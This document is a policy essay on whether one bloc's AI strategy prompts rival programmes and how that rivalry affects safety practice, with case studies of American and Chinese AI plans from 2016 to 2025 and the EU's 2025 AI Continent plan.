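# Regional AI rivalry: whether one bloc's AI strategy sets off others, and what that does to safety

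## How one bloc's programme can set off another's, and how rivalry could reduce safety

Regional AI rivalry is competition over artificial intelligence between blocs. A bloc is a state or group of states with a common AI policy, such as the United States, China, the European Union or the African Union. Governments often justify AI programmes by pointing to what a rival bloc is doing. This raises the questions of whether one bloc's strategy causes others to start or enlarge their own, and whether the rivalry weakens safety practice, meaning what developers and governments do to prevent harm from AI (testing, safeguards, outside evaluation, holding back a release, binding rules). The answers affect which remedies would work. An agreement between rivals might do more for safety than any one country's law if rivalry drives the programmes and the programmes reduce testing, but it would change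 little if each government would have acted anyway.

### Why a second programme follows a first

Strategic imitation occurs when a government starts or reshapes a programme because a rival or a model country has one. The most familiar motive is fear of the rival. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the classic account of how fear works even among states that only want to keep what they have. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own security make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Some protective measures, such as bars on a house's windows, don't threaten others, but a navy can. Britain needed one to keep its shipping lanes open, and any fleet big enough for that job could also raid coasts and cut off colonies, whatever Britain intended. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, Britain called it an offensive weapon,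 which was partly right but overlooked how long German trade had been vulnerable to British ships.

The severity of the dilemma depends above all on what a state expects to lose if it holds back and the other side doesn't. A state can wait for clear evidence only if it could survive being wrong; otherwise it has to act early, on a guess. Leaders also act on how vulnerable they feel, which may be very different from how vulnerable they are. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain if it alone built a line, be much worse off if only Russia did, and spend a good deal of money for no advantage if both did. On this reasoning, the balance of advantage lay with building, but the memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

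For AI, then, a great deal turns on what coming second would cost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the prospect of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could set off an intense security dilemma, and a government that expects the loser never to recover has little reason to wait. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, points the other way: the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two in thirteen months, so a lead buys little time. (That figure describes models that already exist. Someone who believes in a decisive final lead won't find it reassuring.)

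The security dilemma eases when outsiders can tell defensive equipment from offensive, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others. This distinction seems hard to draw for AI. A model that finds security flaws in software can help to fix them or to break in, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case.

Countries often copy each other's policies for reasons other than fear. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy, describe four ways one country's policy can lead to another's: competition, learning, emulation and coercion. The list is useful because each should leave different evidence.

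Economic competition should lead a government to copy the countries that compete with it for investors and customers, which are usually its peers rather than the great powers. One study in the symposium found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties once their main competitors had signed them. In AI, a government might offer tax relief for data centres because a neighbouring country had just done so.

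If governments learn from one another, they should adopt a policy after it has visibly worked elsewhere. Most AI strategies probably don't fit this pattern, since a government that copies a plan a year after its publication has hardly any results to learn from. In the conclusion to a later book on the same theme, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons report strong support for competition and emulation as explanations, and judge that fully rational learning requires more information than governments have.

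Emulation is copying for prestige, or out of a wish to do what respectable states do. A typical sign of it is a policy that exists only on paper. Simmons and colleagues recount that many countries ratified international labour treaties guaranteeing welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, add the desire not to be left behind, which is strongest when an innovation is new and poorly understood. Urgency makes copying without much analysis even more likely. These conditions describe AI policy rather well. Emulation also makes speeches hard to interpret, because a minister who fears a rival's power and a minister who fears looking backward will both talk about "falling behind".

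Coercion, or outside pressure, takes more evidence to establish than the other mechanisms. An investigator has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted this particular policy, and trace how they applied it, such as through a condition on a loan. Coercion can also spread changes other than new programmes. Abiri, for example, describes Washington pressing its allies to loosen their AI rules.

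Governments may also adopt similar AI strategies without copying each other, because they are responding to the same new technology. Holzinger and Knill compare this kind of response to people opening their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm. Policy convergence means that the policies of different jurisdictions become more alike over time, for whatever reason, so it does not by itself show that one government copied another. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found that 71 of the 74 national strategies they coded support domestic AI research. They also warn that similar choices at a similar time may be coincidence, or separate responses to one event.

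The same doubt applies to military AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma than an arms race in the usual sense. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon one can count, and that military spending on it grows far more slowly than spending in real arms races. Even "security dilemma" may be too strong a term if the states are simply modernising in parallel.

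The two explanations can both be true of one programme. A shared shock forces every government to make a decision, but what other governments decide can still influence it. The shock explains why they all have programmes, but not why one government greatly expands its own after seeing another's.

### What rivalry could do to safety practice

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, list race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers", conditions that make every other AI risk more likely and more severe. Their reason is that a race creates pressure to release systems before adequate safety testing. Testing is easy to cut short because it delays the launch right away, while the accidents it prevents go unseen.

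Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between countries that one side will win, puts pressure on AI rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and its supporters warned that without it the country would lose to China. The ban did not become law. Abiri calls the belief that cutting regulation helps a country win the Regulation Sacrifice, and argues that it is mistaken even if winning is the goal, because leads don't last, good rules needn't slow anyone down, and adversaries also get dangerous capabilities that lack safeguards.

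The second of those points is the weakest. Much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental standards, and findings about cleaner cars are a poor guide to safety tests, which may be meant to hold a product back. Abiri's explanation for why the belief persists bears more directly on cause and effect. He argues that companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. If he is right, some of the deregulation that people blame on rivalry would have happened without it.

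Rivals also have reason to keep safety findings to themselves. A developer who discovers that a common safeguard fails could warn everyone else who uses it, but the warning might reveal how the developer's own system works to a competitor, or help an attacker exploit the weakness. Within one country, company lawyers decide whether to share such findings. Between hostile blocs, the decision can fall to security agencies, which tend to be less willing to share.

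Then there is the refusal to slow down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives the reasoning in its barest form.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus its rival's, with a weight for how intense the rivalry is. Under this definition, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure as soon as it stops. That result follows almost automatically because the definition leaves out accidents.

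The possibility of an accident changes the incentives to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race could lead humanity to lose control of AI altogether, in which case nobody wins. Jervis notes that when both sides' worst outcome is that neither gives way, the game becomes Chicken, in which each would rather give way than crash. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But Chicken has its own problem, because each side tries to convince the other that it won't give way.

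Rivalry could also improve safety. A bloc that sells its AI abroad as trustworthy has more to lose from a public failure when customers can turn to a competitor. And a government that worries about a foreign model pays for people and equipment to find out what it can do. Those evaluators can run the same tests on domestic models if they are allowed to.

Blocs may even compete to write the rules. Csernatoni (2024), in *Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the EU's ambition to set a "gold standard" through its AI Act, which regulates AI systems by level of risk, though she doubts that Europe can set a comprehensive world standard alone. Whether such competition raises or lowers standards depends partly on what the rules cover. Holzinger and Knill report that most scholars expect competition to weaken rules on how firms produce something, because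 strict rules raise costs at home. Rules on the product itself can tighten if a strict country may lawfully keep out goods that fail them. A test that every model must pass before sale in Europe works like a product rule, since foreign developers have to pass it too. A limit on training looks more like a production rule, and a company might escape it by training elsewhere.

### Three contests under one name

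"The AI race" can mean at least three things. Companies compete to build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. States compete to control these models and the chips and data centres used to train and run them, and some want sovereign AI, which no foreign government can switch off. Economies compete to use AI in hospitals, factories and offices.

These contests differ in who competes and how they can lose. OpenAI and Google would race each other even if China had no AI industry, so if OpenAI shortened a test for fear of Google, that would not be evidence about rivalry between blocs. The contest for control is more like a race between states, because when one state controls a key technology, another can become dependent on it. The contest to use AI has no fixed end, and several countries can do well in it at once. A latecomer can buy what others built, and careful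 testing may help, since a hospital has good reason to avoid a system it can't trust.

Companies have an interest in presenting their commercial competition as a rivalry between countries. In their 2025 submissions to the US government on AI policy, which Abiri quotes, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". Both firms may have meant it, but they were also asking for policies that would affect their own business, and Csernatoni is right to ask who benefits from such stories.

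### Four questions for any case

A claim that one programme set off another, and that this reduced safety, breaks down into four questions. The same questions apply to a supersonic airliner programme as well as to an AI plan.

One bloc's programme can set off another's only if it came first, and the order of announcements can be misleading. Suppose Northland announces a national AI computing programme in March and Southland announces one in May, but Southland had already funded its programme in the previous autumn's budget. Northland can't have started Southland's programme, though it may have enlarged it. Comparing the autumn and May figures would show whether the programme grew.

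One sign that a programme was a response to a rival's is that decision-makers named the rival when they justified it. Public statements are weak evidence, because a rival is a convenient argument for anyone who already wants money or looser rules. Private papers count for more. For example, a minister might tell parliament that a neighbour's new laboratory leaves no choice, while the cabinet minutes cover only jobs in a struggling port. Silence about a rival proves little either, since few governments like to admit that they copied.

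The hardest question is whether a bloc would have acted anyway, because nobody can rerun events without the rival. The closest substitute is a comparison with a country that saw the same technology but had no reason to fear or copy anyone. Suppose three countries of similar wealth fund AI laboratories within a year of the same striking product launch. Two are old enemies, and the third is on good terms with both. If the third spends as much per head as the enemies do, the product launch probably explains the laboratories. If it spends a tenth as much, rivalry starts to look like a good explanation for the enemies' extra spending.

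To judge how rivalry affects safety, we need to know what safety work a bloc cut, delayed or added in response to a rival. Suppose a government shortens the compulsory test period for new AI systems from twelve months to six, blames a foreign competitor, and doubles the number of testers in the same budget. The hours that testers spend on each system may not have fallen, even though the test period has halved. And if the industry had been lobbying for a six-month period since long before the competitor appeared, the competitor may have had little to do with the change.

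## The American and Chinese AI plans, 2016–2025

### From AlphaGo to the chip controls

Many accounts of the AI rivalry between the United States and China begin with AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a game that originated in China. Two professors who advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the match had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, and China's cabinet, the State Council, published a far more ambitious plan in July 2017. This sequence makes the Chinese plan look like a response to an American challenge.

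The dates don't quite support the idea that the White House reports of October 2016 prompted China's AI planning. China's economic planning agency and three other government bodies had issued a three-year plan for the AI industry five months earlier, in May. The White House reports also hardly treated China as a rival. They dealt mostly with research, regulation and the public benefits of AI. One of them, a research strategy, brought up China mainly because it had overtaken the United States in journal articles mentioning deep learning, the method behind AlphaGo.

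The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan, which *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes as China's central document on AI, set targets for three dates. By 2020, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries and have a core AI industry worth more than 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion at the time). By 2025, it was to lead the world in some AI technologies and have an industry worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, it was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation and have an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan refers to major developed countries that had made AI a national strategy and were trying to seize the initiative, though it doesn't name the United States. The drafters therefore had foreign plans in mind, and the American reports were an obvious example.

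Would China have acted anyway? South Korea offers a useful comparison. Within days of Lee Sedol's defeat its government promised about a trillion won (some $860 million) for AI over five years. South Korea is an American ally with little cause to fear American AI, so the match alone could move a government to spend, though it surely helped that the loser was Korean and the match took place in Seoul. China would therefore probably have had some national AI plan by 2017 without the White House reports. Rivalry explains the plan's ambition better than its existence, since a country that aims to lead the world by 2030 must have somebody in mind to overtake. (Popular accounts sometimes add AlphaGo's victory over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. That came two months before the plan, too late to have started it.)

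American alarm followed the Chinese plan. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, traces the fear of losing back to 2017. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report the article cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

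President Trump issued the American AI Initiative, an executive order, in February 2019, nineteen months after the Chinese plan. The order refers to "strategic competitors" without naming China, and it provided no new money. The Pentagon's AI strategy, published the next day, named both China and Russia. By April 2019, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS. Because the order had no budget and so many other governments were announcing initiatives, the Chinese plan is hardly needed to explain it.

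The evidence that China's plans influenced American policy is stronger for 2021. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its final report that March centred on China: "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans." The commission called for more federal research money, tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request then more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though this was well short of fivefold. Some of the increase would have come anyway, because AI could do much more in 2024 than in 2021. Some may also reflect lobbying, since the software companies Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a bigger budget to counter China and both won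 large defence contracts in the same period.

The export controls of October 2022 are the clearest case of one bloc acting because of the other. They cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and the rule's text cites China's military modernisation as the reason. Without China as a rival, Washington would have had no reason to impose them. According to Transformer, fear of losing a race to AGI also contributed, but it spread among senior officials mainly after the release of ChatGPT, nearly eight weeks after the controls. That fear explains the later tightening better than the first decision.

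China's response to the controls is harder to measure. In 2024 the party leadership adopted a resolution on reform that aimed, among many other things, to overcome the country's technological chokepoints, of which advanced chips are the obvious example. But Beijing had already made self-reliance in chips a goal in Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published in 2015, so the controls can't have started that effort. In a nearly textbook case of the security dilemma, they very likely enlarged it, because China had now lost a supply that it had previously only risked losing.

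### DeepSeek, Stargate and the plans of 2025

Two announcements in January 2025 look like a Chinese move and an American response. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best on many reasoning tests. The next day, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres in the United States.

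Neither Stargate nor R1 can have prompted the other. OpenAI announced Stargate a day after DeepSeek released R1, which is too little time to plan a $500 billion project, and builders had started work on its first site, in Abilene, Texas, in 2024. OpenAI's announcement promised to secure American leadership in AI and didn't mention China, though Trump called China a competitor. OpenAI wanted the computing power anyway, because it was competing with Google and others to build the best model. China may have had more to do with Trump's involvement in this privately financed project than with the project itself.

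DeepSeek's R1 mattered more for how people reacted to it. The American stock market reacted a week after the release, when the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its value in one day. In Europe, both announcements fed into the EU's plans for its own data centres. On the day of R1's release, Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would do the same. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform the previous July, when hardly anyone in American politics had heard of DeepSeek, so R1 served as a justification after the fact.

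Trump then ordered an AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. Its first line says the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI. The plan names China repeatedly and calls for fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, more government purchases of AI and wide adoption of American technology abroad. Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang announced China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, which calls for global solidarity and common technical standards and names no rival. The timing was mostly a coincidence. Chinese officials can't have drafted the plan in three days, the conference takes place every summer, and China had already put forward an initiative on global AI governance in October 2023.

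China's main domestic policy, AI Plus, followed in August. It promotes AI in factories, farms, hospitals, schools and public offices, and aims for use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* notes that Beijing had introduced the programme in 2024, so it did not begin as a reply to the Action Plan. It seems to be modelled on Internet Plus, a Chinese programme of 2015. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke attribute Beijing's redoubled push for adoption to Chinese companies' success in producing models that matched Western ones. If they are right, the programme expanded more because of success at home than because of fear of America.

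The AI Plus document doesn't name the United States, and neither do China's plans of 2017 and July 2025. American texts went from citing China in a statistic in 2016 to describing a race with it in 2025. China's omission is weak evidence of indifference, because Chinese planning documents often refer to "developed countries" or "chokepoints" where an American document would name China, and readers in Beijing know that the United States controls access to the chips.

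### The dispute over whether this is a race

In Washington, politicians from both parties believe that the US is in an AI race with China. Biden said in his farewell address in January 2025 that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI. At a Senate hearing that May, which Abiri cites, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

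These statements can be read in several ways, and the dispute is mainly about the strongest reading. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls it the dominance doctrine. On this view, AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI, so progress no longer depends on the pace of human researchers. Whoever gets there first pulls further ahead each month, and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. The leader uses its systems to design weapons and defences that no rival can match. It can then easily disarm the others or force them to stop their own AI programmes. If all of this is right, coming second by a few months could be as bad as never having started.

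Some prominent people in the industry hold a version of this view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies should restrict rivals' access to chips while they build their own lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electric power. In the same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper that opposes such a race, judged that the idea had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy, and that most of Washington wanted only to keep a general technological lead.

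In a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI may one day give the leader a lasting advantage, but denies that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. He calls that story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", in a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. He and Loke also claim that Chinese policy aims to use AI to develop the economy, and that the contest to reach AGI is between American companies, which point to China to justify it.

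The Transformer article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* relies partly on his work, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than it might seem. But other specialists read the Chinese record in much the same way. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now, and that AI Plus fits this habit.

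The Chinese documents mostly support the second claim. AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI once, as something to explore alongside other fields of AI. In the party newspaper, China's top planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, inventions whose benefits came as they spread through an economy. A state-led attempt to build AGI would probably require gathering computing power in one place, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do so. A concentration of chips on that scale would be hard to hide, even if the published plans left out the government's real aim.

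Chinese officials have also backed AGI, though they may not mean what Americans mean by it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, officially said that China should attach importance to developing AGI, and the city of Beijing hosts an institute devoted to it. But the Chinese term can mean simply "general-purpose AI", and the institute's head, Zhu Songchun, doubts the American approach of using ever more computing power for language models. He thinks that real AGI would need a body and experience of the physical world.

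Among Chinese companies, however, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that AGI is a key goal, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has said much the same, according to the Green European Journal. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. These firms have far less money than their American competitors. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Even so, by some estimates the best Chinese models are only three to six months behind the best American ones. If American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably follow closely, according to an essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

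This weakens the third claim more than the first two. The American firms would still compete without China, but Chinese companies now affect what they do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves report that freely downloadable Chinese models changed decisions by OpenAI and other American companies about releasing models openly. In a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. His description fits the evidence of 2026 better than a race among American companies alone.

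China's focus on using AI rather than pursuing AGI may also depend on its limited resources. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on computing power. If so, part of China's apparent restraint results from American chip controls and might fade as chips become easier to get. The Trump administration has already allowed Nvidia to sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, under certain conditions. The decade-old Internet Plus policy suggests that China's preference for use predates the chip shortage, but it can't show what Beijing would choose if it had all the chips it wanted.

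Most of this evidence doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's argument, which never required China to be racing already. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to start taking AGI seriously later, and warned that the situation could then change very quickly. Evidence about Beijing's plans in 2025 or 2026 can't rule that out. It does bear on how urgently Washington must act, and it raises the possibility that Aschenbrenner's own advice would backfire, since a trillion-dollar American effort to win would be among the likelier things to make Beijing take AGI seriously.

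Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it believed the strong version. A government that expected the loser never to recover would be unlikely to sell advanced chips to its rival. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. By that definition the two countries are competing, because China also promotes its models abroad, especially in poorer countries, and wants its companies to need nothing from American suppliers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke don't deny this kind of rivalry, and call some of it inevitable. Their argument against a race to superintelligence is strong with regard to the Chinese state, but it doesn't rule out competition for markets and control of technology.

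### How talk of a race can help to start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of an actual AI race from those of the race narrative. An actual race gives developers reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and it raises the risk of conflict between states. The narrative can do damage even when nobody is racing. For example, if officials wrongly believe that a rival state is months away from a breakthrough, they may turn down a joint agreement on testing, and a minister who asks for six more months of checks will seem naive or even disloyal.

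*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) argues that a race makes technical precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". The remedy still depends on whether the race is real. Two governments that are racing need an agreement they can verify. If one has merely misread the other, better information about the rival's budgets and plans could help a good deal.

The narrative of an AI race can also produce one. If an American president announces that his country will achieve global dominance in AI, planners in Beijing can't tell how much of this is meant for American voters, so the cautious course is to assume that he means it. They put more money into frontier models and domestic chips. Officials in Washington then cite that spending as proof that China was racing all along, and ask Congress for more money. This can happen even if neither government wanted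 a race at the outset. Jervis's account of the navies describes the same process, but speeches make it worse because leaders declare in them the purpose that a fleet alone leaves unclear.

Describing the rival as having worse values makes the cycle of rivalry harder to leave. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, observed that people commonly justify the urgency of beating China by assuming that the United States would build better values into its AI. To people who see the contest as one between good and bad values, compromise looks like betrayal. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks) attributes the narrative mainly to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security. Once AI is treated this way, people who would otherwise ask whether a programme is worth its cost tend to defer to those with access to secret reports. *Safety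 Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that unreliable AI in critical infrastructure itself harms security, because it gives adversaries new weaknesses to exploit.

*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, treats the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy as the main danger of the arms-race framing. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing's power lies less in its accuracy than in its capacity to come true. Yet the same critics maintain that the Chinese state still isn't racing to AGI, even though Americans have talked about an AI race with China since 2017. If talk were enough, nine years of it should have had more effect. The chip controls have influenced Chinese policy more clearly than any speech has.

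Talk of an AI race has had a more visible effect in the United States than in China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The Pentagon's budget and the industry's campaigns against regulation suggest that lobbyists agree. The talk may therefore have drawn the United States into racing behaviour well before China.

The rhetoric has probably damaged cooperation on safety as well, though here too its effects are hard to separate from those of government policy. Chinese AI specialists set up a government-backed counterpart to the West's AI safety institutes in February 2025 and proposed international work on preventing serious risks. The international network of such institutes had left Chinese institutions out. The US government also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's main research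 institutes, on a trade blacklist, which further complicated joint work. By May 2026, when Transformer published its article, the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, so the rhetoric hadn't made contact impossible.

American rhetoric about AI dominance may weaken people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at a meeting there pointed to the plan's opening line about global dominance and said it made things very hard for those in China pressing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and the critics don't name a Chinese safety rule that was dropped because of such rhetoric.

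## The EU's AI Continent plan and the strategies of other continents

On 9 April 2025, eleven weeks after the announcement of Stargate and the release of DeepSeek's R1, the European Commission published a plan to make the EU a leader in AI. The Commission proposes EU laws and runs the EU's common programmes, but national governments hold most of Europe's public money, and private companies own most of its data centres. Much of the plan therefore depended on persuading those governments and companies to pay for it.

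### What the Commission proposed

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) has five parts, the first of which is computing power. The EU was already setting up AI factories, public supercomputing centres that also offer data, training and technical help to researchers and companies. It had chosen 13 of them by April 2025, and the best equipped have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors. The Commission also wanted up to five AI gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 processors, which it hoped would be enough to train frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI had already built a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis in 2024.

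The plan says the next frontier models should bring a leap towards AGI. TechBriefly (2025) complained that the Commission had accepted hype about AGI and "frontier models", terms that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic popularised. If that is right, the Commission was imitating companies at least as much as governments.

Companies also need ordinary data centres to run AI models and adapt them to their own work. The Commission wanted to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Builders often wait more than four years for permits, so the Commission promised a law to speed up approval for centres that use energy and water efficiently.

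The second part of the plan concerns data labs, attached to the AI factories, which would pool records from organisations in the same field, such as health or energy. Seventeen member states had also begun to pool text and speech in European languages so that developers could train models for more of those languages. The third part promotes the use of AI, since only 13.5 percent of EU companies had adopted it by 2024. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) followed in October, with about €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes. The fourth part offers courses, fellowships and easier immigration for AI specialists.

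In the last part of the plan, which covers regulation, the Commission set up a help desk for companies that must comply with the AI Act and asked them which duties caused trouble, with a view to "possible simplification". The plan did not itself remove any duties, and it presented safe AI as a selling point for European companies. But its lists of planned actions include no money for safety testing of the models to be trained in the gigafactories. The Commission may have thought that the AI Act covered this, because duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to apply from that August. Even so, one might have expected a programme meant to bring frontier training to Europe to pay for more people to check the results.

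### How much of the €200 billion was new

The best-known figure, €200 billion, came from an AI summit in Paris two months before the plan. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen (2025), welcomed a private initiative that had pledged €150 billion for AI in Europe and said the EU could "top up" this sum by €50 billion under a scheme called InvestAI. According to Fortune (2025), more than 60 companies backed the private initiative, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral.

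Three quarters of the total was thus money that private investors had set aside and said they intended to spend on AI opportunities over five years. No law obliged them to spend it. Some of it would surely have gone into European AI anyway, since investors were looking for AI companies everywhere in 2025.

The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) only partly explains where the public quarter, €50 billion, would come from. The part it explains was money the EU had already budgeted. The initial funding would come from existing EU programmes for research, digital technology and investment, and member states could add money from their existing allotments of EU regional development funds.

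The same announcement included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, which also mixes public and private money. The EU budget was to "derisk" other investors' money, which usually means that public money takes the first losses if a project fails. Private investors then face less risk and may invest more. The April plan describes €20 billion as the amount the Commission aimed to mobilise. It also raised the number of gigafactories from four to "up to" five without raising the sum.

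The firmest figure is the €10 billion for supercomputers and AI factories, which the EU and its member states fund jointly. But it covers 2021 to 2027, a budget period that began long before Stargate. About €700 million more was for research calls on generative AI, under a programme that began in January 2024.

Stargate's $500 billion was largely a promise too, as the American plan relied on private investors. Comparing the two headline figures therefore compares ambitions more than spending. By the end of 2025 the EU had selected 19 AI factories but no gigafactory, and the official call for bids, due in the last quarter of the year, had been delayed. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones*, a progress report from a year after the plan, still listed the gigafactories as "coming soon".

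### Rivals in the plan and in its predecessors

The AI Continent plan mentions the United States and China in one sentence, which says the EU lags behind both in data-centre capacity. Its introduction says the global race for leadership is "far from over", a phrase von der Leyen had used in Paris. She had named both countries there, and had rejected the idea that Europe was too late and the advice to copy them. She said Europe should build on its own strengths in industry and science.

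The model that she and the plan openly cite is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. CERN pools money from many countries to build machines that none would build alone. The comparison suits shared research better than commercial AI, because CERN publishes its results and has no product to sell. The comparison also lets the Commission propose a project on an American scale without seeming to follow the United States.

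A footnote points to a more specific worry about American export controls. The plan says that recent geopolitical events have shown the value of secure supplies, and the footnote cites a joint statement that two commissioners issued in January 2025 to object to a new American rule on exports of AI chips. The outgoing Biden administration had designed the rule largely to keep chips from China, but it also capped sales to some EU member states. (The Trump administration dropped it in May.) This resembles Jervis's security dilemma, except that the harmed party was an ally, because the US tried to protect itself from China and the EU concluded that it needed its own processors.

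Europe was worried about its rivals years before the AI Continent plan. The Commission's first AI strategy, of April 2018, cited China's aim of world leadership by 2030 and American spending on AI research. It compared private AI investment of €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe in 2016 with €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It also set a goal of more than €20 billion a year in public and private investment over the following decade. That December, the Commission published a coordinated plan with the member states. In April 2021 it repeated the €20 billion goal, revised the coordinated plan and proposed the AI Act.

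The main parts of the AI Continent plan therefore came from earlier EU policy. The 2018 and 2021 documents already covered computing, data, skills, adoption and trustworthy AI. TechBriefly also traces the plan's reliance on data centres and data to the 2021 strategy. AI factories came from a January 2024 package, and von der Leyen had promised an adoption strategy and a European AI research council before her re-election that July. Europe would very probably have had another AI plan in 2025 even if nobody had announced Stargate.

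The Commission announced the gigafactories in a paper on competitiveness on 29 January 2025, eight days after Stargate and nine after R1. Officials must have drafted much of that paper earlier, and a report on Europe's lagging economy by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for more computing power in September 2024. But the size of the InvestAI figure, and how quickly it appeared while its funding was still unclear, suggest that the American announcement led the EU to enlarge an existing programme.

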